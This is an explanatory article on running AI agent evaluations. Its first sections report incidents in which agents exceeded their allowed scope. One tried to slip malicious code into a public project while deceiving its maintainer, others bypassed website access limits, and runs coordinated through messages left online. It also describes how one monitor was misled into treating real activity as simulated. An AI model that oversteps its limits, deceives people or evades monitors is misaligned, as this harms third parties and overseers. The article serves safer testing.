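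AISI's *Incident Report* describes a milder case of the same problem, in which the sandboxes worked as intended. In 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, virtual machines isolated each run from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the agents had internet access, and one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to use. Agents in later runs found and used these. Each run started from a fresh virtual machine, but what earlier agents had left online was still there. An evaluator who lets agents write to any outside service therefore cannot assume that each run begins from the same state.

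### Access left open on purpose

AISI had enabled internet access partly so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

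On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on July 25, but nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

AISI identifies two weaknesses in its design. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An impossible task pushes an agent to look beyond the permitted options, so checking that tasks are solvable improves safety as well as protecting the score. Such checks would not have been enough here, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

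AISI now requires a justification for internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. If the agents mainly needed to download tools, local copies might have provided most of the benefit at far less risk.

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October were less severe, and not all came from evaluations. During tests and internal use, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for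 its internal evaluations. This makes those evaluations safer but gives Anthropic less direct evidence of how its models act on the live web, where customers use them.

### Testing and monitoring isolation

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices. The checklist below combines those practices with AISI's changes and simple tests for the faults described above.

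Before a run:

- From every machine in the environment, try to reach an outside website, the host machine and another attempt's sandbox. Use the same images and settings as in the real run, and cancel the run automatically if a forbidden connection succeeds. Repeat this before every evaluation, since a change of settings can reopen a connection.
- Have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. Do this offline under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds.
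- Run the reference solution under the same network policy. A solution that downloads a package may work on the author's computer and be impossible in the sealed environment.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. Leave out any claim about the environment that nobody has tested.
- Check that no fictional company or server shares its name with a real one. Addresses ending in .test or .example are safe, because internet standards reserve them for such uses.
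- Keep access keys, tests and reference solutions outside the agent's sandbox.

During a run:

- Record network traffic on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and raise an alarm at any connection outside the policy.
- Give an automatic monitor the scope of the exercise and let it block an action, end the run and alert a person. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its incidents when it tested them afterwards.
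- Have the monitor check actions and traffic as well as the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.
- Put someone on duty, including at night and on weekends, who has the authority to stop every run at once. Three of Anthropic's four incidents were single runs, and the runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

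The evaluator should draw up the list of contacts in advance. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27, but it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. If isolation fails, these people need to know:

- The person on duty and the security team, who stop all runs that use the same setup and preserve the records.
- The owners of the affected systems, who may not have noticed, and any platform the agent used. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what the agent had left there.
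- The national cybersecurity authority, if outside systems are involved. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.
- The model's developer and the company that built the environment.
- Every other group that uses the environment. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments from the same partner, and a fault in a shared environment can affect everyone who runs it.
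- An independent investigator, in serious cases. METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outside researchers investigate the worst of them or at least review the findings.
- Anyone who relies on the scores, since attempts that reached outside systems or one another are no longer valid measurements.

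## Running the evaluation: machines, repetition and cost

A sound task with a sound grader can still give different scores on different computers. In one Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing Python's usual data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but with too little the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, so the amount of memory available helps determine which models pass.

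### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model.

Each Terminal-Bench task has a recommended amount of memory and processor power, but the software that runs containers has separate settings for the amount it guarantees a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's cloud provider allowed such spikes. The line `memory_mb = 2048` in the earlier file task also doesn't specify whether the number is a guarantee, a limit or both.

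Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. It gives error rates for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

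Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly just prevented crashes. Success rates barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve the task. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points. More than half of that rise must therefore have come from attempts that would not have crashed with less memory. The extra memory made the benchmark easier by letting agents install large packages and run memory-intensive test suites.

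Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher hard limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee met this condition. A small experiment is so noisy that almost any difference in scores would meet it, so developers need enough attempts to show that the difference is small. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to choose the resource settings for version 4.0.

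The effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several Claude models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

### Time, concurrency and the model's servers

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gupta and colleagues removed the time limit as well as the memory limit, and pass rates rose by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough time. Time spent installing packages and repeating failed requests also counts against the time limit.

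Running many attempts at once can slow the model's replies. If an agent needs 80 replies from its model and each takes 10 seconds, it finishes in just over 13 minutes, within a 15-minute limit. If 50 attempts share one connection to the model and each reply takes 12 seconds, the same agent needs 16 minutes and fails. Gupta and colleagues also say that packing several tasks onto one machine causes trouble. Evaluators can check for crowding by rerunning some of the timed-out tasks one at a time.

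Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's servers, though it did not measure this. It suggests running a public benchmark at several times and on several days.

An open-weight model's score also depends on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got different scores. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits or cut answers short. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss did equally well at all three levels. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) add in the HAL paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, that some hosts replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name. Two groups can therefore use the same container, harness and model name and still test different models.

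### Why the same agent scores differently each time

Scores also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models with two harnesses at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

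Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size based on one run.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, and a tiny difference can change which token gets the highest probability. The effect of that change can grow over the remaining steps. In one case, the model Qwen3-32B tried the same Django task twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second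 searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

A temperature of 0 can also change what the evaluator is measuring. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Repeated runs are a better remedy. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about 2 × (2.8 σ/Δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed:

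| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These figures are for 500 tasks, and random variation averages out less over a smaller set. If the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 were equally unpredictable, σ would be about 4.1 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 67 runs of each agent.

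Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. With the R2E-Gym harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (an @5 score) but only 15.5% in all five, so on 37.4% of the tasks the result depended on the attempt. A user who can check the work and try again may care most about the @5 score, while someone who lets the agent act unsupervised needs the figure for all five.

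### One hundred tasks, one run or five

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent always solves 70 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 80%. The likely error in a measured score depends on what the score is supposed to represent.

If only these 100 tasks matter, all the uncertainty comes from the 20 unpredictable ones. Let *pᵢ* be the chance of solving task *i*. A single attempt then has a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is 0.25 for the unpredictable tasks and 0 for the rest. The average over all 100 tasks is *W* = 0.05. With *N* tasks and *R* runs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true score, is

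√(*W* / (*N* × *R*))

If the tasks stand for a wider population, such as all the command-line work that a company might give the agent, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. Another 100 tasks might have included more that the agent can't solve. Let *B* be the variance of *pᵢ* from task to task. Here it is the average of *pᵢ*², which is 0.75, minus the square of the average, 0.64, so *B* = 0.11. The standard error becomes

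√((*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*)

In percentage points, the results are:

| Question | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the agent do on these 100 tasks? | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| How well would it do on tasks like these? | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. After five runs averaging 80%, the interval is 78% to 82% for the first question and 73% to 87% for the second.

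In *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication, the US standards agency NIST calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is the right choice for checking whether another group has reproduced a score, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that most readers want generalized accuracy and criticizes Terminal-Bench's developers for error bars that reflect only repeated runs.

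The larger figure may still be too small. It is valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, but developers usually pick them by hand, often for difficulty. The tasks must also be unrelated. If 30 tasks come from one software project, an agent that misunderstands the project may fail them all. Miller shows how to correct for related questions, and on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

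A common mistake is to treat five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. This gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too large for estimating how much the score would vary if the same tasks were run again, and too small for estimating how much it would vary on new tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found that this mistake made the standard error about twice as large as it should be in the first case and about half as large in the second.

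They also calculated that, for the second question, even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. In the example above, the limit is 17%. Agents may gain more from repetition, since Zhou and colleagues tested single answers at a low temperature. DeepSWE-preview got the same result in all five attempts on only about 63% of its tasks.

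### Why paired comparison helps

A second hypothetical agent does exactly as well as the first, except that it always solves 4 of the 10 tasks the first never solves, so its expected score is 84%. If an evaluator runs each agent five times and treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points for the wider population of tasks. A 4-point lead is smaller than that standard error, so the evaluator could not distinguish it from chance.

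The evaluator can compare the agents more precisely by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. The same 70 tasks are easy for both agents and the same 6 are impossible, so an unlucky choice of tasks would lower both scores and have little effect on the difference between them. The standard error of the paired difference is 2.4 points, about half that of the unpaired difference, with no additional attempts.

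For these 100 tasks alone, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and pairing doesn't change it because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The second agent's lead is 2.8 standard errors on this benchmark but only 1.7 for similar tasks in general. The evaluator has good evidence that the second agent is better on the benchmark, but needs more tasks to find out whether it is better in general.

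Repetition and pairing work well together. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model in training. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints of each version.

Most agent benchmarks are still too small to detect modest differences. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, even with pairing. By the same formula, the smallest difference that a benchmark of 66 tasks can reliably detect is about 11 points. Pairing requires both agents' results on every task, so others cannot use it when a group publishes only its total score.

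### What an evaluation costs

HAL's evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, or just under $2 per attempt. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 to run Harbor's 54 benchmarks. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 6,627 tasks, or about 318,000 attempts at roughly $1 each.

These averages hide large differences. When HAL's developers collected prices in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. Longer tasks also use far more tokens. Shi and colleagues' attempts averaged about 710,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 used about 20 million per attempt, if its 6.5 billion tokens covered five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. (Published cost figures can also be wrong.)

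*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 in model fees for one agent on eight benchmarks. Five runs would cost about $4,000 per agent, which is small for an AI company but a lot for a university group that wants to compare 20 agents.

Staff time adds to the cost. Before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Running a benchmark's tasks one at a time could take weeks more, and HAL's developers cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. This doesn't reduce model fees, and it can cause the crowding described above.

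### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the budget covers 500 attempts. To estimate how the agent would do on similar tasks, the evaluator should run 500 different tasks once each, if that many are available. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 3.5 for 100 tasks run five times each.

New tasks are not free, however, and the flaws in SWE-bench Pro show how much checking they need. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task when the evaluator has to pay for the tasks as well:

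*R* = √((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt))

If a new task costs $200 to write and check and each run costs $2, the formula gives about seven runs per task in the example. Using somewhat more or fewer runs makes little difference to precision.

If the benchmark is fixed and only its own tasks matter, the evaluator should use the repeats on tasks whose results are uncertain. In the example, an evaluator who somehow knew which 20 tasks were unpredictable could run the other 80 once each and use the remaining 420 attempts on those 20. The standard error would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 points. The final score must still give every task equal weight, because counting successes across all 500 attempts would give 56% instead of 80%.

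Nobody knows in advance which tasks these are. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, therefore first run every task a few times and then assign the remaining attempts according to the results. For budgets of 8 to 64 attempts per task, this reduced the variance by 13 to 34% on average compared with repeating every task equally often. Perfect advance knowledge would have reduced it by about 60%. Their tests used questions and short programs, however. Agents usually get only three or five attempts per task, which leaves few to assign after the first stage.

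Evaluators who can barely afford one run should still repeat some tasks. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in one run. It might pass the same 80 every time, so a second run would give the same score. Or it might have an 80% chance of passing each task, which would give a standard error of 4 points on this benchmark. A single run can't distinguish the two cases. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, therefore run every task once and repeat a random subset, chosen before they see any results. With 880 coding tasks and 220 repeats, their confidence intervals were narrower than those from simple random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

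Running fewer tasks can also save money, but the share needed varies widely between benchmarks. According to *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), 15% of the tasks were enough to decide between agents on AppWorld, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%.

### What to report

For other groups to interpret and reproduce a score, its publisher should state:

- the guaranteed and maximum memory and processor power for each container, the type of machine, and how many attempts ran at once
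- the limits on time, turns and tokens, and whether the grader scored attempts that timed out
- the company that hosted the model, the dates, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- the number of runs, whether the score is an average or an @k score, the standard error and which question it answers, and the results for each task
- how many attempts failed for technical reasons, with the causes and how they affected the score
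- which tasks the evaluator left out, and why

Runs that crash can matter as much as any of the effects above. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, excluded about 27% of attempts from its analysis of failures because of infrastructure errors. For example, if 44 of 100 attempts pass, 29 fail and 27 crash, the score is 60% if the evaluator drops the crashes and 44% if they count as failures.

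Neither rule is right for every crash. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up programs, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores those in which the agent used too much memory. This is sensible because only the memory failure is the agent's mistake. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) instead lists every error and keeps all of them in the score. In its comparison of two agents on Terminal-Bench, the tests for the same five tasks timed out for both, which may make both scores too low but doesn't affect the difference between them.

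The rule for timeouts affects the score too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed when the grader checked what the agent had left behind.

When something outside the agent causes a failure, it is usually best to run the task again. Epoch AI does this for its public results and, except in extreme cases, reports a score only once no errors remain. The evaluator should decide whether to rerun a task based on the cause of the failure, without looking at the grade. Otherwise the agent gets extra chances on the tasks it failed.

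Leaving out tasks can also shift a score. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, according to Epoch AI. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

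## Comparing models and harnesses

A shared environment lets evaluators change one part of an agent while the tasks, starting states and grader stay the same. What the scores can tell them depends on which part they change:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under one harness | tasks, grader, harness | model | Which model does best in this harness? |
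| Harnesses under one model | tasks, grader, model | harness | Which harness suits this model? |
| Whole products | tasks, grader | model and harness together | Which product should a customer choose? |
| Accuracy against cost | tasks, grader, price list | model, harness or both | How much accuracy does a given budget buy? |

Other settings, such as reasoning effort, have to match too. In their Harbor study, Shi and colleagues used each company's default effort, which was medium for GPT-5.4 and high for Claude Opus 4.6. Public leaderboards often run GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, so its scores there are not comparable with its Harbor scores.

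### InterCode's prompting methods

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested three multi-turn prompting methods that were in effect simple harnesses: "Try Again", ReAct (a thought before each action) and Plan & Solve (a plan first). They ran all three with gpt-3.5-turbo on the same tasks.

| Method | SQL: success | SQL: invalid commands | SQL: turns | Bash: success | Bash: invalid commands | Bash: turns |
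|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | 47.3% | 46.4% | 7.25 | 46.5% | 24.9% | 6.15 |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 6.9% | 5.30 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 4.40 |
| Plan & Solve | 49.1% | 16.2% | 4.29 | 28.0% | 53.3% | 6.65 |

ReAct came first on SQL and last on Bash, which Yang and colleagues attribute to differences between the tasks. Most SQL tasks are questions about an unfamiliar database, so the agent has to look things up and adjust. It issued far fewer invalid commands with ReAct. Bash tasks more often consist of several steps, which makes planning useful. This may explain why Plan & Solve beat ReAct on Bash, but not why "Try Again", which offers no guidance, beat both by a wide margin.

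The stopping rules could explain much of that margin, because only "Try Again" ended automatically at a full score. The ReAct agent had to decide when to stop, and on Bash it used fewer than half of its ten turns on average, so it may often have stopped too early.

Because the rule favors "Try Again" in both environments, ReAct's 11-point lead on SQL is probably an underestimate. Its 26-point deficit on Bash may be partly or wholly due to the rule. Counting a ReAct attempt as solved if any of its turns received full marks would remove some of the bias, but it wouldn't show what an agent that stopped early would have done next.

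### Whether the model or the harness matters more

The 16 combinations of model and harness that Shi and colleagues ran on 54 benchmarks in 2026 allow a much larger comparison. Each of the eight models ran in Terminus-2 and in its developer's own harness: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. Since some benchmarks are much harder than others, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each benchmark its own level:

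score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark effect + error

The model effects spanned 45.1 percentage points, from GPT-5 nano at the bottom to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. The harness effects spanned 8.7 points, from Terminus-2 to Codex. The range for models was 5.2 times as wide, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more.

That ratio depends heavily on which models are in the study. GPT-5 nano is a small, cheap model that few people would consider substituting for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, spanned only 10.6 points, or 1.2 times the harness range.

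The harness range also depends on which models ran in each harness. Codex ran only OpenAI's models, so the 8.7 points are those models' average gain when they switched from Terminus-2 to Codex. Switching from Terminus-2 to their own company's harness gained Anthropic's models 4.2 points on average and Google's 0.5. Because no model ran in another company's harness, the formula can't show whether Gemini CLI is a weaker harness than Codex or whether Terminus-2 suits Gemini.

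In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often matters more than the model when comparable frontier models perform long tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. They argue that the harness controls what information the model receives, what is kept for later steps and how soon errors are reported back, and that a better model can't make up for information it never receives. They accept that an experiment could refute their claim if it varied both the model and the harness and found that scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

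*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this kind of experiment. It tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with one attempt at each. The grader gives partial credit for each finished part of a task, but gives zero if the agent takes a prohibited action such as disclosing sensitive data.

Two of the ten models were small models that the team hosted itself. Across the other eight, model averages range from 65.8 to 70.7 (4.9 points) and harness averages from 64.4 to 68.7 (4.3 points). Most of the harness range comes from one weak harness, Nanobot. Without it, the harness averages span 1.4 points and the model averages 5.2, which weakens the support that the similar ranges seem to give Zhang and colleagues.

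On average, the choice among the stronger harnesses mattered less than the choice of model, but a poor harness could lower scores as much as a weaker model could. Some pairings of model and harness also did worse than the averages indicate. Kimi-K3 scored 69.5 in OpenCode and 60.0 in Claude Code. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models opened the same files through the shell.

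No harness was best for all ten models. Yao and colleagues tested whether picking one for each model would help, using some tasks to choose the harnesses and others to measure the results. Compared with using a single harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points.

### Changing the harness or running it again

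Most harness comparisons rest on a single run, so chance may explain part of the differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how large that part is. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a shell. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the agents had no network access except to the model. Liu and Han then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, they counted how many had a different result from one run to another:

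| What changed between the two runs | Median share of tasks with a different result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On these tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han also checked whether one harness reliably won on particular tasks. For two of the models, they looked at the tasks on which a pair of harnesses produced different results in both runs. The same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven, which is about what chance would produce.

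A single run can easily be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The same caution applies to InterCode's comparison of ReAct and Plan & Solve, where only 21 of the 76 Bash tasks solved by at least one method were solved by both. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the methods bring out different abilities, but two runs of the same method would also have differed on some tasks.

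Liu and Han did find harness effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because of a limit on the length of each reply. When the limit cuts off a reply, Claude Code prompts the model to continue but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Testing only one of these models would therefore have misled an evaluator about how well OpenCode works with the other.

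Some measured differences between harnesses come from faults in how they were connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with a complete version. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares five harnesses with Kimi-K3 at a fixed reasoning effort. It reports that several started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, and the agents then spent many turns on import errors unrelated to the task.

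Very large gaps also appear when a harness suits the task poorly. Zhang and colleagues quote results from HAL in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in a harness built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose one. Liu and Han compared three mature coding harnesses, so their results are of little use for judging gaps like this.

### Accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues designed the HAL study to include cost from the start, and recorded the tokens and price of every attempt. They chose nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. For most benchmarks they used an existing harness built for those tasks, and on three they also tried a general-purpose harness of their own.

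The results are presented as a Pareto frontier, the set of agents that give the highest accuracy for their cost. This version of the frontier also accounts for mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent solves 20% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 40% at $3. A user who divides the tasks evenly between them can expect to solve 30% at an average of $2 per task, so an agent that solves 28% at $2 is not on the frontier.

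On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, but a very cheap model can reach the frontier with low accuracy, so this does not make it the most capable model. All nine models are now out of date, but the size of the price differences is still instructive. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 cost $171 with a harness called SeeAct, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with one called Browser-Use. Their accuracy differed by two points.

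That example compares whole products, so it cannot show whether the model or the harness caused the extra cost. The wider results suggest that the pairing mattered, since Anthropic's models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Specialized harnesses were more accurate than the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the small SWE-bench set, but the general harness cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons. More reasoning effort also costs more, but it did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

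Liu and Han found that harnesses differed more clearly in cost than in pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

The cost depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with every request, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's fixed text (instructions and tool descriptions) is about 16,600 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent's is about 800. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 1.66 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent never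 shortens the history. A customer therefore can't estimate the cost of a harness from its design alone.

Prices also change faster than token counts. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier for one benchmark when the horizontal axis showed dollars, and for three when it showed tokens. If a group publishes separate token counts for new input, cached input and output, others can recalculate the costs at current prices.

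### A common harness or native ones

For Harbor-Index, their set of 82 hard tasks, Shi and colleagues published results with both kinds of harness. Each pair attempted each task once.

| Model | Other harness | Pass rate there | Pass rate in Terminus-2 | Cost there | Cost in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 28.0% | 19.5% | $178 | $155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 20.7% | 15.9% | $269 | $293 |
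| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 13.4% | 11.0% | $74 | $89 |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 8.5% | 9.8% | $205 | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 6.1% | 8.5% | $191 | $33 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 4.9% | 4.9% | $201 | $36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 4.9% | 3.7% | $177 | $35 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3.7% | 6.1% | $66 | $18 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 2.4% | 2.4% | $49 | $4 |

The top three models all did better in their native harnesses, with 51 passes in total against 38 in Terminus-2. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 23 tasks against 16. The other six ran in Claude Code, which is not their native harness, although the original table lists it under that heading. They passed 25 tasks there and 29 in Terminus-2, at roughly 4 to 12 times the cost. (Part of the extra cost may come from the service that hosted these models, which reused little cached input.)

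The top three models rank in the same order in both columns, but mixing the columns would change the order, because Opus 4.8 in Claude Code has a higher pass rate than GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2. A leaderboard that lets each group choose its own harness can produce this kind of comparison.

When models are tested with the same harness, tasks and settings, a difference in their scores must come from the models or from chance. This makes a common harness the better choice for tracking progress from one model to the next.

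The main objection to comparing models in a single harness is that no harness is neutral. The results show how well each model works in that harness, which may suit some models better than others. Terminus-2 lacks image and web tools, and it makes the agent plan, execute and finish in sequence, with no built-in step for checking and correcting the work. On Harbor-Index, 42% of attempts in Terminus-2 ran out of time, compared with 26% in the other harnesses. The time limits were strict, typically 1.2 times the fastest run by a frontier model, so an attempt could fail just because the harness was slower. Training can also create a bias. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

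How much this objection matters depends on the tasks. Repairing text files requires little more than a shell, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified when averaged over four models. For tasks with images or web pages, a shell-only harness can hide a model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one fixed harness and disclosing it, or testing every model in several. Testing in several takes more runs but shows whether the ranking depends on the harness.

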